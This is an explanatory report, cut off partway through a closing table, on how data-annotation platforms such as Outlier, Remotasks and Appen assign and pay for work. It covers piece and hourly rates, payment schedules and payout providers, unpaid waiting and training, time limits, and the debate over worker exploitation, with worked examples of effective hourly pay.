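# Pay, payment reliability and multiple jobs among data annotators on Remotasks, Appen, Outlier and similar platforms

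## How annotation platforms assign and pay for work

Data annotation is the work of labelling, rating, correcting or writing material that companies use to train and test AI systems. Much of it is done through annotation platforms, websites that divide a client's project into small tasks and pay people to do them. The client, often a large AI developer, buys the finished data. The workers are usually independent contractors working from home, and the biggest platforms have hundreds of thousands of them. Their income depends on how the platform assigns and prices tasks, and on when it pays.

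### What annotators do

The simplest jobs involve marking up images. An annotator draws a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph and labels it, and a developer uses many thousands of such images to train a driving system. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, also covers people who sort text by sentiment, transcribe speech, or check a trained model's answers for accuracy and safety. The work recurs because models drift or are used in situations that their training data did not include. Even simple labelling can take thought. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* gives the example of deciding whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counts as clothing.

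Chatbots added writing and grading to annotation work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers and the developer retrains the model on those rankings. According to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, workers on the platform, which specialises in chatbot training, write prompts, rank answers and improve weak ones. AFP (2025) reported that as the models improve, developers need graders who know mathematics, chemistry or a less common language. The tasks do not always match the recruiting pitch. Down (2026) reported for the Guardian, in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, that Outlier had recruited experts in medicine, physics and economics, but workers found themselves combing Instagram accounts and transcribing pornographic soundtracks.

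*Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of online task workers in Europe, distinguishes preparing data and verifying outputs from "impersonation", in which a person does by hand work that the customer believes the software is doing.

### The companies and their brands

The American company Scale AI runs Remotasks and Outlier. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta, according to AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*. Scale AI's clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, AFP reported. Google was another large customer but reportedly cut ties after the Meta deal.

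Outlier is now the main brand. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published in October 2026 by the Austrian privacy group noyb, puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. The company says "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure is accompanied by the number of people who did paid work in a given month, which could be far lower.

It is less clear whether Remotasks still takes workers. SideHusl's *Remotasks get paid for online work*, a review of the site for American freelancers, says that Remotasks and Outlier largely merged in 2024 and that Remotasks workers get their assignments through Outlier. But in September 2025 Remotasks' *Earn in $USD doing online tasks from Asia* still invited people with no experience to sign up, and in March 2026 its *Community Guidelines* still explained how it allocated tasks, with a warning that it was "not available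 in all regions". Remotasks has left Kenya. It seems to remain an entry point for workers in parts of Asia and perhaps the United States, though an open sign-up page does not prove that tasks are available.

Appen, which dates from 1996, moved its workers from an older system, Appen Connect, to a new platform named CrowdGen in September 2024. CrowdGen uses a different payment provider, so every existing worker had to set up a payout method again, and the migration also caused payment faults. Appen sells to nearly all the large technology companies. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big Tech should be held accountable* covers a study by the research group SOMO in which Google was the exception. Google had ended its contract after American data workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. SOMO counted 18 data-work suppliers for Amazon alone. A client with that many suppliers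 can easily move a project from one to another, and an annotator at the platform that loses the project may see only an empty queue.

The main rivals are Surge AI, with more than $1.2 billion in revenue, and Mercor, which managed over 30,000 contractors in April 2026. It is often unclear who owns a platform. Privacy International notes that observers have long suspected that Surge AI is behind DataAnnotation, which recruits under its own name. Mindrift and Alignerr recruit for similar work. AI developers also buy annotation from outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance, but those firms organise the work through offices and managers, and their pay problems are different.

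### One task from client to payout

When a developer wants, for example, several thousand chatbot answers ranked by people who know chemistry, it places the order with a platform, which writes instructions, gives the project a code name and looks for workers. The workers may never learn who the client is. Kenyan annotators who spoke to The Verge in 2023 did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale AI, and their projects had names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". An order can also pass through several firms. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes subcontracting that runs from an American company to a Chinese platform, then to a Japanese one, then to a Spanish one, which recruits people in France.

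To join Outlier, a chemist needs a CV, a LinkedIn profile, and a valid ID and phone number from their country of residence. General sign-up takes 30 to 90 minutes, including skill screenings and an identity check. noyb calls the check "invasive biometric verification" and has filed five complaints about Outlier's data collection with European regulators. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, and no regulator had established wrongdoing as of November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Under Scale AI's *Working Location Policy* (2024), anyone on a generative AI project may work only from their one "Primary Country", so someone who moves abroad has to send support a new government ID before they can continue working.

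Each project then has its own entry test. Workers read the guidelines and complete assessment tasks, and Outlier says they start earning only at the next stage. SideHusl says the same happens at Remotasks before every assignment. Mindrift's *FAQ* describes a newer, lighter route that lets people reach tasks within minutes without a CV, though specialised projects still require one.

Workers who pass the test get access to a queue of tasks, which may be empty. A project opens when a customer needs data and closes when the customer has enough. Outlier warns workers to expect periods with no work, but says these "usually don't last too long". *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an article in the Italian magazine IrpiMedia, draws on 35 interviews by the research group DiPLab. It reports that Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers see at once, and that the first to click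 on a task gets it. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will come, and they aren't paid for waiting online. The interviewees reported limits of around twenty minutes a task, with half pay for anyone who overran.

Remotasks allocates work by onboarding status, equipment and location. CrowdGen matches people to projects by background, skills and language. Timers are common, and on Remotasks a task left idle too long goes back to the pool for someone else to claim.

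Submitted work then goes through review. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older general marketplace for small online jobs, the client sets the time limit and decides whether to approve the work. On a dedicated annotation platform, the worker deals with the platform instead. Mindrift typically does not approve tasks that fall short of its quality standard. Appen counts hours or units, which its software tracks automatically on some projects and workers enter themselves on others. CrowdGen's *General payments FAQ* lists the statuses these entries then pass through, from "Pending Approval" to "Ready for Payment" and "Payment Complete", with "Pending Review" for a payment that someone has flagged. A worker who disputes one day's hours gets the money for the other days first.

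Workers are independent contractors throughout, which means they are self-employed and in most countries have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or sick pay. Outlier's terms explicitly classify them this way, and workers have challenged such terms in court. If the classification holds, most countries' wage laws do not require the platform to pay for time spent on screening, tests and waiting, whereas an employer would usually owe wages for at least some of that time.

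### Piece rates, hourly rates and bonuses

Platforms pay for work in two basic ways. A piece rate is a fixed payment per accepted task, however long it took. An hourly rate pays for recorded time, which a timer may limit to less than the worker needed. Outlier uses both and quotes $10 to $50 an hour, depending on skill, location and type of task. It sets the rate for each task, so the rate can change within the same project, and workers see it before they accept. Some projects add rewards for specific outcomes.

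A platform may combine the two forms by advertising an hourly rate but paying per task. Mindrift gives the example of two people on a project quoted at $30 an hour, one of whom finishes ten tasks in an hour and the other three. If the platform reached $30 by assuming six tasks an hour at $5 each, the first person would earn $50 and the second $15. Mindrift presents this difference as a normal feature of task-based pricing, which it is. But the advertised rate, meaning the pay stated in a job advertisement or on a project page, then depends on a guess about how fast people work, and workers can't check that guess before trying the tasks.

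Rates can also change with supply and demand. According to Privacy International, former Scale AI employees described a system that, like surge pricing at a ride-hailing company, adjusts pay based on how many annotators are available and how quickly the client needs the work. Outlier describes much the same thing in milder terms, as matching "expert availability with customer needs."

### When the money arrives

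Outlier pays every Tuesday for work done from the previous Tuesday through Monday at midnight UTC. Appen pays by the 14th of each month for the previous month's work, according to CrowdGen's *Choose how you get paid*. Alignerr pays for each Monday-to-Sunday week by the following Friday, according to its *When do I get paid?* page. The last column of the table below is based on these rules.

| Platform | Work period | Payment date | Days from work to payment |
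|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Tuesday to Monday | Next day, Tuesday | 1 to 7 |
| Alignerr | Monday to Sunday | By the following Friday | 5 to 11 |
| CrowdGen (Appen) | Calendar month | By the 14th of the next month | Up to 44 |

In this report, a payment is late if it arrives after the date the platform promised. An Appen worker who does a job on 1 March may be paid as late as 14 April and still be paid on time. This affects any count of late payments, because a worker used to being paid on Tuesdays by Outlier may well call a normal Appen payment late.

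Some platforms pay workers only after they request a withdrawal. TranscribeMe, a transcription company, sets a $10 minimum and a Thursday morning deadline for these requests, according to its *How often do you pay workers?* Workers who miss the deadline wait another week.

Platforms usually pay workers through an intermediary such as PayPal or Payoneer rather than directly into a bank account. The intermediary holds the worker's details, converts currency where necessary and takes a fee. Outlier offers PayPal, Airtm (a digital wallet) and ACH, the American bank transfer system. CrowdGen uses a provider named Dots, which can send the money to a local bank, PayPal, Payoneer or Airtm. CrowdGen warns that workers may receive slightly less than the dashboard shows because of provider fees. Its built-in wallet lets them save up earnings and withdraw less often.

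Which of these payout routes a worker can use depends on where they live. Dots' *Other Information* listed four payout methods for Australia in 2024, one for Algeria and none for Albania. Alignerr uses a single provider in each country, and the worker cannot change it. Mercor pays through Stripe in most places and through Wise in a few, including Brazil and Nepal, and its *Supported countries* also lists places it cannot pay. Each intermediary also adds a step the worker has to get right. CrowdGen can pay into a PayPal account only once it is fully verified, and it locks the choice of payout method from the 6th to the 15th of each month, while it processes payments.

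### What the evidence can and cannot show

Outsiders estimate annotators' pay from sources of very uneven quality. Job advertisements are the easiest to collect. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracked 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Offers in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at Surge AI. These advertised rates don't show how many people got the work or how many hours it lasted.

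Companies have records that nobody else has, but they choose which statistics to publish. Outlier's *A better way to pay* reports that the platform resolved 96% of pay-related inquiries within 10 days over a 12-week period. It does not give the number of inquiries or how many ended with the worker receiving money, and the figure excludes workers who gave up without writing to support.

Fairwork (2025), a research project on platform labour, scored 16 platforms, including Remotasks, against common standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards a point only where it finds verifiable evidence that a platform meets a threshold, so a missing point may reflect bad practice or a lack of documents. The contracts score does not measure how often platforms pay late.

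Court filings and regulatory complaints can make public contracts, messages and pay records that would otherwise stay private. Until a judge or regulator rules, they present only one side's case, and the people in them already had a grievance. Interviews help explain how workers lose pay. DiPLab's 35 interviews explain how a batch of tasks disappears within seconds, but they are not enough to estimate what share of 900,000 people lose pay that way.

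Surveys are the best way to estimate how many workers have a given experience, but only the platforms have the full lists of workers needed to draw a random sample. Researchers instead use convenience samples of people they can reach through online forums, unions or personal contacts. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey-based report on American data workers by the trade union CWA and its partners, appears on a page that also invites readers to send in their own stories. This is a sensible way to find people who work alone at home, but it is also likely to attract those with complaints.

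A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 annotators have lost pay. Half of them answer a survey about pay, but only a tenth of the other 900 do. The researcher gets 50 answers from the first group and 90 from the second, so 36% of respondents report lost pay, although only 10% of all annotators have lost it. Ten times as many responses at the same response rates would still give 36%. A survey can also underestimate lost pay. If researchers post it as a paid task on a platform, it reaches only people with working accounts and misses anyone whose account the platform has suspended or closed (known as deactivation).

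Even a platform's own list of accounts would not show exactly who does the work. Some accounts are dormant, some people hold accounts on several platforms, and others rent theirs out. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which owners of American and European accounts hire someone elsewhere, usually in a poorer country, to do the tasks, and the two split the money. A European account rented out this way is recorded as one well-paid worker in Europe, and the person doing the tasks isn't recorded anywhere.

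## What platforms, critics and workers say about the work

Neither the platforms nor their critics deny that tasks can run out, that many projects pay by the task, or that the contracts treat workers as self-employed. They disagree about whether workers are making a fair trade of security for freedom or being made to pay costs that a business would normally cover.

### The platforms' defence

Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a short public answer to the company's critics, describes Remotasks as a place for "flexible, gig-based data annotation work", where the supply of tasks rises and falls and most people work part-time or to add to a main income. It gives no figures to support that last claim, which matters because people with no other income lose their only pay for the day when the queue is empty. In Fairwork's survey of 776 people, 58% said that online platform work was their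 main source of income, but the survey covered translators and freelancers as well as annotators, so it doesn't show whether Scale AI's claim is true of Remotasks.

The platforms also stress that the work is optional. According to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Scale AI told the research group SOMO that its workers "choose when and how much they work". In *What you can expect from CrowdGen*, Appen says it does not normally set schedules and lets people work for its competitors, except on some projects where the client objects. It also says that people who do badly on one project can still apply for others, provided they haven't broken its rules. Few ordinary employers offer all of that, and it lets the platforms answer complaints about low rates by saying that workers can turn tasks down.

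Scale AI says its economists review pay rates every quarter, considering local rent, healthcare and transport costs, and that it works with the Global Living Wage Coalition. In 2023 its website said it was "proud to pay rates at a living wage". By 2026 it was telling SOMO that it had safeguards to keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage, which is usually lower than a living wage.

Appen's wording has also varied. When it launched its code of ethics, Appen called paying above minimum wage everywhere "our goal", and in the current *Crowd Code of Ethics* it says it will "strive" to do so. In a statement about working conditions, Appen (2025) wrote that "contributors are paid above minimum wage for their region", a claim that pay records could disprove, unlike a goal. It also told SOMO that new pay rates ensured at least the equivalent of the minimum wage.

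Appen told an Australian broadcaster that it had set a base rate of $2.00 an hour in Kenya, compared with a statutory minimum wage of $0.73. According to 7 News' *Australia* (2025), Appen could not explain how it guaranteed an hourly rate for work it paid by the task.

A platform that pays by the task can meet an hourly minimum wage if it knows how fast people work. Fairwork's method, which follows British government guidance, takes the average number of tasks workers finish in an hour and divides it by 1.2 to allow for slower newcomers. It then divides the minimum wage by the result. If Kenyan workers averaged 12 tasks an hour, the calculation would use 10, and each task would have to pay at least 7.3 cents to meet the minimum wage, or 20 cents to meet Appen's own floor. Fairwork also asks for evidence that at least 85% of workers earn more than the minimum. Appen showed Fairwork a minimum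 wage policy but got no point for it, because a platform must first show that it pays people on time for all completed work.

In Tan and Cabato's (2023) Washington Post investigation of Remotasks in the Philippines, *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, Scale AI spokesperson Anna Franko called payment delays and interruptions "exceedingly rare". The company points to round-the-clock support, an anonymous hotline and trained specialists who review pay disputes. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, acknowledged problems more readily. In Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*, she calls them "a very common thing for any rapidly growing platform" and says a new support system resolves 90% of pay queries within three days. Scale AI later announced more detailed payment information, a support team four times its former size,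 and a way for workers to name a back-up project in *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025).

Fairwork, a critic of the platforms, confirmed some improvements. It found that Remotasks had begun paying for the time workers spend loading and reviewing a task before annotating, capped the number of tasks one person could claim, and started monitoring how many workers were active. Scale AI objected in a published reply that the evaluation was "overly subjective" and missed other changes, such as base payouts meant to reduce unpaid time.

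Scale AI's own survey covered more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, over six times as many people as Fairwork reached. Nearly 75% rated their experience four or five out of five, and over 80% rated the flexibility at least four. But the company gives no response rate and doesn't say whether it asked anyone whose account it had closed.

### Who pays for idle time, training and mistakes

Critics compare the platforms with ordinary employers, which have to pay staff during slow periods and training, and which absorb most of the cost of mistakes. A platform that pays only for accepted tasks can leave workers to wait and train without pay and to bear the cost of their own mistakes.

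The Oxford researcher Jonas Valente argued to the Post that Scale AI sells clients high-quality data while making individual workers bear much of the cost of ensuring that quality. Filipino workers told Tan and Cabato that when a reviewer rejected a task, they might have to redo it, or be paid as little as 2% of the original amount, or nothing. The terms allowed the company to withhold payment for work it judged inaccurate. Valente objected that the rules were so vague that the company could decide whether to pay after the worker had finished.

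AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker who had built up about $20 to $30 comparing pairs of AI answers, then got an email about a policy breach and lost both the account and the money. The worker's story alone doesn't show who was right. Platforms face fraud, including people who lie about their identity or have a chatbot write answers that should come from a human, and Scale AI says it is trying to catch them without locking out honest workers. But when a platform wrongly closes an account, it keeps the money and the worker has to prove the mistake.

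One argument is that platforms have little incentive to reduce idle hours they don't pay for. Having ten people wait for one task costs a platform little, and it may even gain because the client's batch gets done faster. An employer that pays for idle hours has a reason to keep them short, by planning better or hiring fewer people.

Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that it had recruited people to Outlier with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to cut their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). His central allegation was that Scale AI had misclassified workers as contractors when California law would count them as employees. His lawyers accuse the company of "a model of exploitation" in Clarkson Law Firm's *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*. Scale AI has since settled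 misclassification claims for $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, but a settlement doesn't establish whether the workers were employees.

The Philippines may have no rules to enforce for annotation work. Cheryll Soriano, who studies digital labour at De La Salle University in Manila, told the Post that platforms sidestep labour law and set their own terms, leaving "a total absence of standards". The head of the government department that regulates the technology industry broadly agreed, calling annotation an "informal sector" without protective mechanisms.

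### Few buyers and too many workers

Critics say workers can't demand a higher rate to cover their unpaid hours, and blame both monopsony and an oversupply of labour.

A monopsony is strictly a market with a single buyer, but economists also use the word for any employer with the power to set wages. They measure that power by the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage change in the labour offered to an employer when the employer changes its pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, an employer that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose all its workers. The fewer workers who leave after a pay cut, the more power the employer has to set wages.

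The standard model turns this into a formula. Suppose an hour of annotation is worth v to the buyer, who pays w. A small pay rise brings in extra hours, each of which earns the buyer v − w, but it also makes every existing hour more expensive. Profit is highest where the two effects balance:

w = v × e / (1 + e)

where e is the elasticity. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines earlier reviews of labour markets in general, gives a median elasticity of 1.4 from studies that measure it directly. At that value workers would get 58% of what their work is worth. After corrections the gap is much smaller, with pay about 12% below that worth.

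*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk by analysing a large set of posted tasks and re-examining five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave a labour supply elasticity of around 0.1, meaning that a client who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its labour.

At 0.1, the formula implies that workers would get 9% of the value of their work, which is hard to take literally. Employers may have more power than they use, because minimum wages, union contracts and ideas of fairness hold them back. Self-employed annotators mostly lack minimum wages and union contracts, so the result should worry them more than it would a nurse. However, the study measured clients who set their own prices on Mechanical Turk, so it doesn't show how much power Outlier or Appen has.

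Monopsony can be a reasonable description of this market even though, by one count that Silva cites, almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI. Joining another platform means more tests, perhaps another identity check, and a queue that may turn out to be empty, so a worker who has qualified with two platforms gets little benefit from the others.

The platforms themselves depend on powerful clients. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of an annotation company's revenue. Google accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue before ending their contract in 2024, a year after the project's American workers won a pay rise. Google said it wanted to be more efficient, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise was the reason, but it would make any platform nervous about agreeing to another.

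An oversupply of workers can push pay down even where no buyer has much power. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with Remotasks' Philippine affiliate told the Post that auctioning work globally had created a "race to the bottom". Around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela in 2021, pay on some projects in the Philippines fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to a former employee of the affiliate. Reporters on a project supported by the Pulitzer Center collected thousands of Mindrift's job postings and concluded that the platform hires large numbers of workers despite having limited work, so that it looks big enough to win contracts.

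The effect of a minimum rate depends on why pay is low. If buyers are holding pay below what the work is worth, a minimum rate could raise pay without reducing the amount of work. If pay is low because so many people will accept it, a minimum rate in one country may just send the work to another. Both explanations are probably partly true.

### Posada's argument about Venezuela

In his book *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026), the Yale sociologist Julián Posada argues that economic crisis has created an oversupply of educated people willing to work for a few dollars, and that platforms have sought it out. He interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and analysed web traffic and annotation instructions. The title refers to economies that take resources out of a region while the profit goes elsewhere, a pattern he thinks the production of AI data follows.

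Posada told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that the project began after a colleague looked at where visitors to annotation sites came from. Many came from countries with large outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines, as expected. But many also came from Venezuela, and nobody knew why.

The book's opening pages, which the website Just Tech reprinted as *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), describe one family. Rogelio, a computer science teacher, and María, an administrative technician, had left Venezuela for Colombia, where he sold goods on the street and she worked in a nail salon. The pandemic ended both jobs, and they returned to Venezuela. A friend told them about Remotasks and a similar platform, Hive. Their 13-year-old son tried Hive first, on an old computer the government had given to schoolchildren,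 and eventually earned 18 cents. Rogelio made just over $2 on his first day and moved it to PayPal to check that the money was real.

Soon all four were annotating, and in December 2020 they made $20 in one day, their best day. Within months, pay had dropped sharply and Remotasks had ended its hourly wage programme. By the summer of 2021, they could no longer reach Hive's $5 weekly minimum for withdrawals.

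MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* reports a similar case. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya joined Appen as a student in Venezuela while preparing for a career in oil. She wanted the kind of extra income that Scale AI describes, but the work became her full-time job when the economy collapsed.

These cases make it plausible that platforms benefit from crises, but it is harder to show that the business depends on them. Posada chose Venezuela because its traffic stood out, so his interviews can't show how annotation would fare without places like Venezuela. Plenty of work also goes to Americans with degrees, who have other options. Posada's answer, as Hendrix summarises it, is that gig-style terms are now spreading even to doctors and lawyers. That would show that the model can spread beyond the crisis that helped build it, which is slightly different from showing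 that it depends on crises.

### Whether the work beats the alternatives

Even if Posada's history is right, these people may have had no better option. The family had lost its income before it found the platforms. In the Philippines, Remotasks workers could at first earn up to $200 a week, when six days at the minimum wage paid $36 to $60. People in poorer countries also give up part of their pay to use the rented American and European accounts that AlgorithmWatch described, which they would be unlikely to do if they had better work nearby. But this only shows that rich-country rates appeal to them, not that the rates offered where they live do.

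The good rates did not last in either place, however, and a job can easily be better than the alternatives where those have collapsed. A person can gain from a job and still get far less than the buyer would have paid if pressed, which is the situation the monopsony argument describes. Paul, a 25-year-old in Cagayan de Oro, told Tan and Cabato in July 2023 that he had decided to quit Remotasks. A month later he was still there because he didn't know where else to go. A platform could cite him as someone who keeps choosing the work. Philip Alchie Elemento, a former worker, thought Scale AI could exploit Filipinos "because they know we don't have a choice".

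### What workers value and what they ask for first

Workers often like what platforms advertise. Abdi, a Kenyan who told Fairwork his story, took out an education loan, bought a laptop and started on Remotasks while at university. He valued earning money around his studies, and later moved to other platforms that became his main income. Gabriela Sanders, a former elementary school worker in the United States, trains AI on Outlier for about 40 hours a week and fits the work around her family. María and Rogelio could work from home and were paid in dollars, which mattered a lot in a country with rampant inflation. Even after their income had dried up, they told Posada they were grateful for what the platforms had given them.

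Flexible hours help workers only if tasks are available. Alejandra, an Appen worker in Peru, didn't want a nine-to-five office job, and at first she found the work exciting and the pay prompt. But some days no tasks appeared until 6 p.m., just as she finished the hours she had set aside. She would get an alert, open her computer and find that other people had taken all the tasks. She started checking her phone throughout the day and sometimes worked past two in the morning.

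When Fairwork asked 448 workers which rights mattered most to them, 33.3% named the local minimum wage and 18.3% named payment for all completed work. Less unpaid labour came next at 10%, followed by social security at 8.7% and limits on working hours at 7.1%. These workers used many kinds of platform, but annotators' own demands are similar. In the petition *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, workers make four demands, none of them about the pay rate. They ask first for the release of money they have already earned, then for written reasons when an account closes, a fair appeal, and an end to closures without notice while a payment is pending.

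### Four questions that evidence could answer

Appen's figure of $2.00 an hour in Kenya and Scale AI's description of its pay guardrails may both be accurate for the hours that the companies count. Critics want to divide the same pay by all the hours workers spend, including time waiting for tasks and taking tests to qualify for them.

Platforms and workers could both be right about how often pay fails, because they may be counting different things. Suppose 1% of weekly payments go wrong at random. The company would see a rare fault, but about 40% of people who worked for 50 weeks would have had at least one bad payment, and many of them would call the platform unreliable. Real faults also cluster, since a broken payout system or a disputed project affects many people at once. Tan and Cabato found that notices of late or missing payments were common on Remotasks' internal messaging platform.

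A survey that only counts sources of income would not distinguish a teacher who annotates in the evenings from someone who has joined five platforms because none has enough work. To find out whether people hold several jobs by choice, a researcher has to ask why they do it and whether they would drop the other work if one platform offered steady hours.

Contractors who are owed money can use the platforms' support tickets, hotlines and appeals. Workers in the Philippines told the Post that tickets often went unresolved and that they could lose their accounts for complaining. One of them, Benz, said Remotasks had removed him while it owed him more than $150. That is between 15 and 25 days' pay at the Philippine minimum wage, and probably far less than it would cost him to sue a company in San Francisco.

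## How the advertised rate becomes effective hourly pay

A worker on $15 an hour earns that rate only for the hours the platform counts. Effective hourly pay spreads the same money over all the hours the work takes:

effective hourly pay = (money received − fees) / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The unpaid hours are those spent waiting for tasks, training, taking tests and disputing pay. The fees are what payment providers and banks deduct before the money reaches the worker. The formula excludes tax, which also reduces what workers keep. A worker in Virginia who earned $14 an hour at the outsourcing firm Telus told CWA that about $12 was left after tax.

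John, who lives in Brighton, told AlgorithmWatch that he joined Outlier in December 2024, shortly before starting a PhD in literature. His rate was $15 an hour, then a few cents above the British minimum wage. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. He earned at most $540, because Outlier paid him less when he overran and for some extra training tasks. Over all 48 hours, that is at most $11.25 an hour.

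Before deductions for rejected work and fees, effective pay is the advertised rate multiplied by the share of hours the platform pays for. John was paid for 75% of his hours, so he lost a quarter of his rate, as would someone on $50 an hour with the same share. Suppose a worker on $20 an hour is also paid for 75% of their hours, has 5% of that work rejected without pay, and loses 3% of the rest to fees. They end up with $13.82 an hour, and unpaid hours account for $5 of the $6.18 they lost. The rejection and fee percentages are made up, but unpaid time will usually be the largest loss for anyone with long waits or frequent tests.

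The hardest part of calculating effective hourly pay is deciding which hours count, and two people with identical weeks could honestly report different rates. Time spent at a desk refreshing an empty queue is clearly time on the job. Someone who keeps their phone with them at dinner in case a task appears is less free than usual, but that is also personal time. An hour spent waiting for Outlier tasks while doing paid tasks on another platform should be counted only once.

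### What American data workers reported

The most detailed recent figures on waiting come from a US survey of 160 data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups ran the survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the workers. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. From these medians, the groups calculate annual pay of $22,620, which assumes 29 paid hours in every week of the year.

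Most respondents (85%) said their employer expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. Two-thirds (66%) spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got any pay for time without tasks.

Not all of the respondents worked for gig platforms. They named 28 companies, and the largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. GlobalLogic supplies raters for Google's products, some of them through at least seven staffing firms. Respondents also named Appen, Mercor, DataAnnotation and Amazon Mechanical Turk, as well as Accenture and Cisco. About four in five were employees with a right to the minimum wage, so the median of $15 is weak evidence of what Outlier or Appen pays.

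Contractors in the sample had a median of $20.50 an hour, though only 21 of them gave a usable figure. The median was $21 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees. If 29% of a contractor's hours are unpaid, $20.50 an hour falls to about $14.60, the same as the part-time median if the employer pays for every hour.

The table below uses the survey's medians to illustrate how waiting affects pay. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week.

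| Unpaid hours a week | Total hours | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | $15.00 |
| 3 | 32 | $13.59 |
| 8 | 37 | $11.76 |

This is an illustration, not a survey result. The worker with the median wage may not be the one with the median hours, and some employers paid workers for the time they spent waiting. Missouri's minimum wage was $13.75 an hour at the time, so three unpaid hours a week would put this hypothetical worker just below it. Reaching the federal minimum of $7.25 would take 31 unpaid hours a week.

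Only 22 survey respondents had ever worked out their effective pay, including waiting time. Of those, 16 (73%) believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. This is worrying, but the group is very small, and people who already suspect they're underpaid are probably the most likely to do the calculation. "Some period" could also mean a single week or a whole year.

Workers may also have to be available at night to get tasks, which a count of hours doesn't show. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told CWA that good tasks went fast and that finding them took a lot of unpaid "hunting". Well-paid work sometimes appeared in the middle of the night, so she and others left their computers on and started at 3 a.m. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails about new tasks would arrive at around 1 a.m. and that the tasks were gone by morning.

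Some platforms now pay for part of this time. Remotasks, for example, pays for loading and reviewing once a worker has claimed a task, but the longest waits usually come before the worker claims one.

### Training and entry tests

In the American survey, 56% of contractors said they weren't paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Among all respondents, 53% said they weren't paid for the tests that qualify them for work.

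An unpaid test lowers effective hourly pay more when the project that follows is short. For example, after a two-hour unpaid test for a project at $20 an hour, effective pay is $19.05 an hour if the project lasts 40 hours, but $13.33 if it lasts four. A person who had worked for several platforms, including Outlier, told CWA that workers could also pass a test, qualify and then get no tasks. John spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened.

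Training time lowers effective hourly pay more on short projects than on long ones. If John had stayed on one project for 360 hours, his 12 hours of training would have lowered his hourly pay by about 48 cents instead of $3.75. An annotator who moves to a new project every few weeks loses pay to training each time.

Platforms can reasonably compare a first entry test to a job interview, which employers don't usually pay for either. The comparison is weaker by the fifth test, when the platform already knows the worker and is moving them between its own clients. Unpaid training is even harder to defend as part of an application. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads a research unit at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that companies present training as a qualification, and so as a benefit to the worker, when most of what people learn is useless outside the project.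 If she is right, workers do the training unpaid while the platform gets nearly all of its value.

It can also be unclear whether training is required or optional. A Welocalize rater in Ohio told CWA that employers "suggest" training to avoid paying for it. Workers also have to keep learning after a project starts. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were quickly revised three or four times, wasting hundreds of hours of workers' time, some of it unpaid. The same worker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. That figure is untested, but clearer instructions would presumably save the client money too.

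Outlier pays for onboarding on some projects. It warned in its British job advertisements that lower rates might apply to "non-core work", such as onboarding and overtime. AlgorithmWatch points out that one of these advertisements left out that the lower rate could be zero.

### Task time limits

Many projects allow a set number of minutes for each task. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time", and more than half of those thought it was often too short to do the task accurately.

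Pay for work past a task's time limit depends on the project. A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations told CWA that raters were allowed five minutes per video, though a video could last three hours, and that a rater who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch that when they ran out of time, they could abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate, and that on some projects they got nothing if they still hadn't finished when the extra time ran out. They could pause Outlier's timer to go to the toilet, so toilet breaks were unpaid.

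These rules have very different effects. The table shows four versions for a made-up worker on $30 an hour who takes 30 minutes to do a task with a 20-minute limit.

| What happens after 20 minutes | Pay for the task | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
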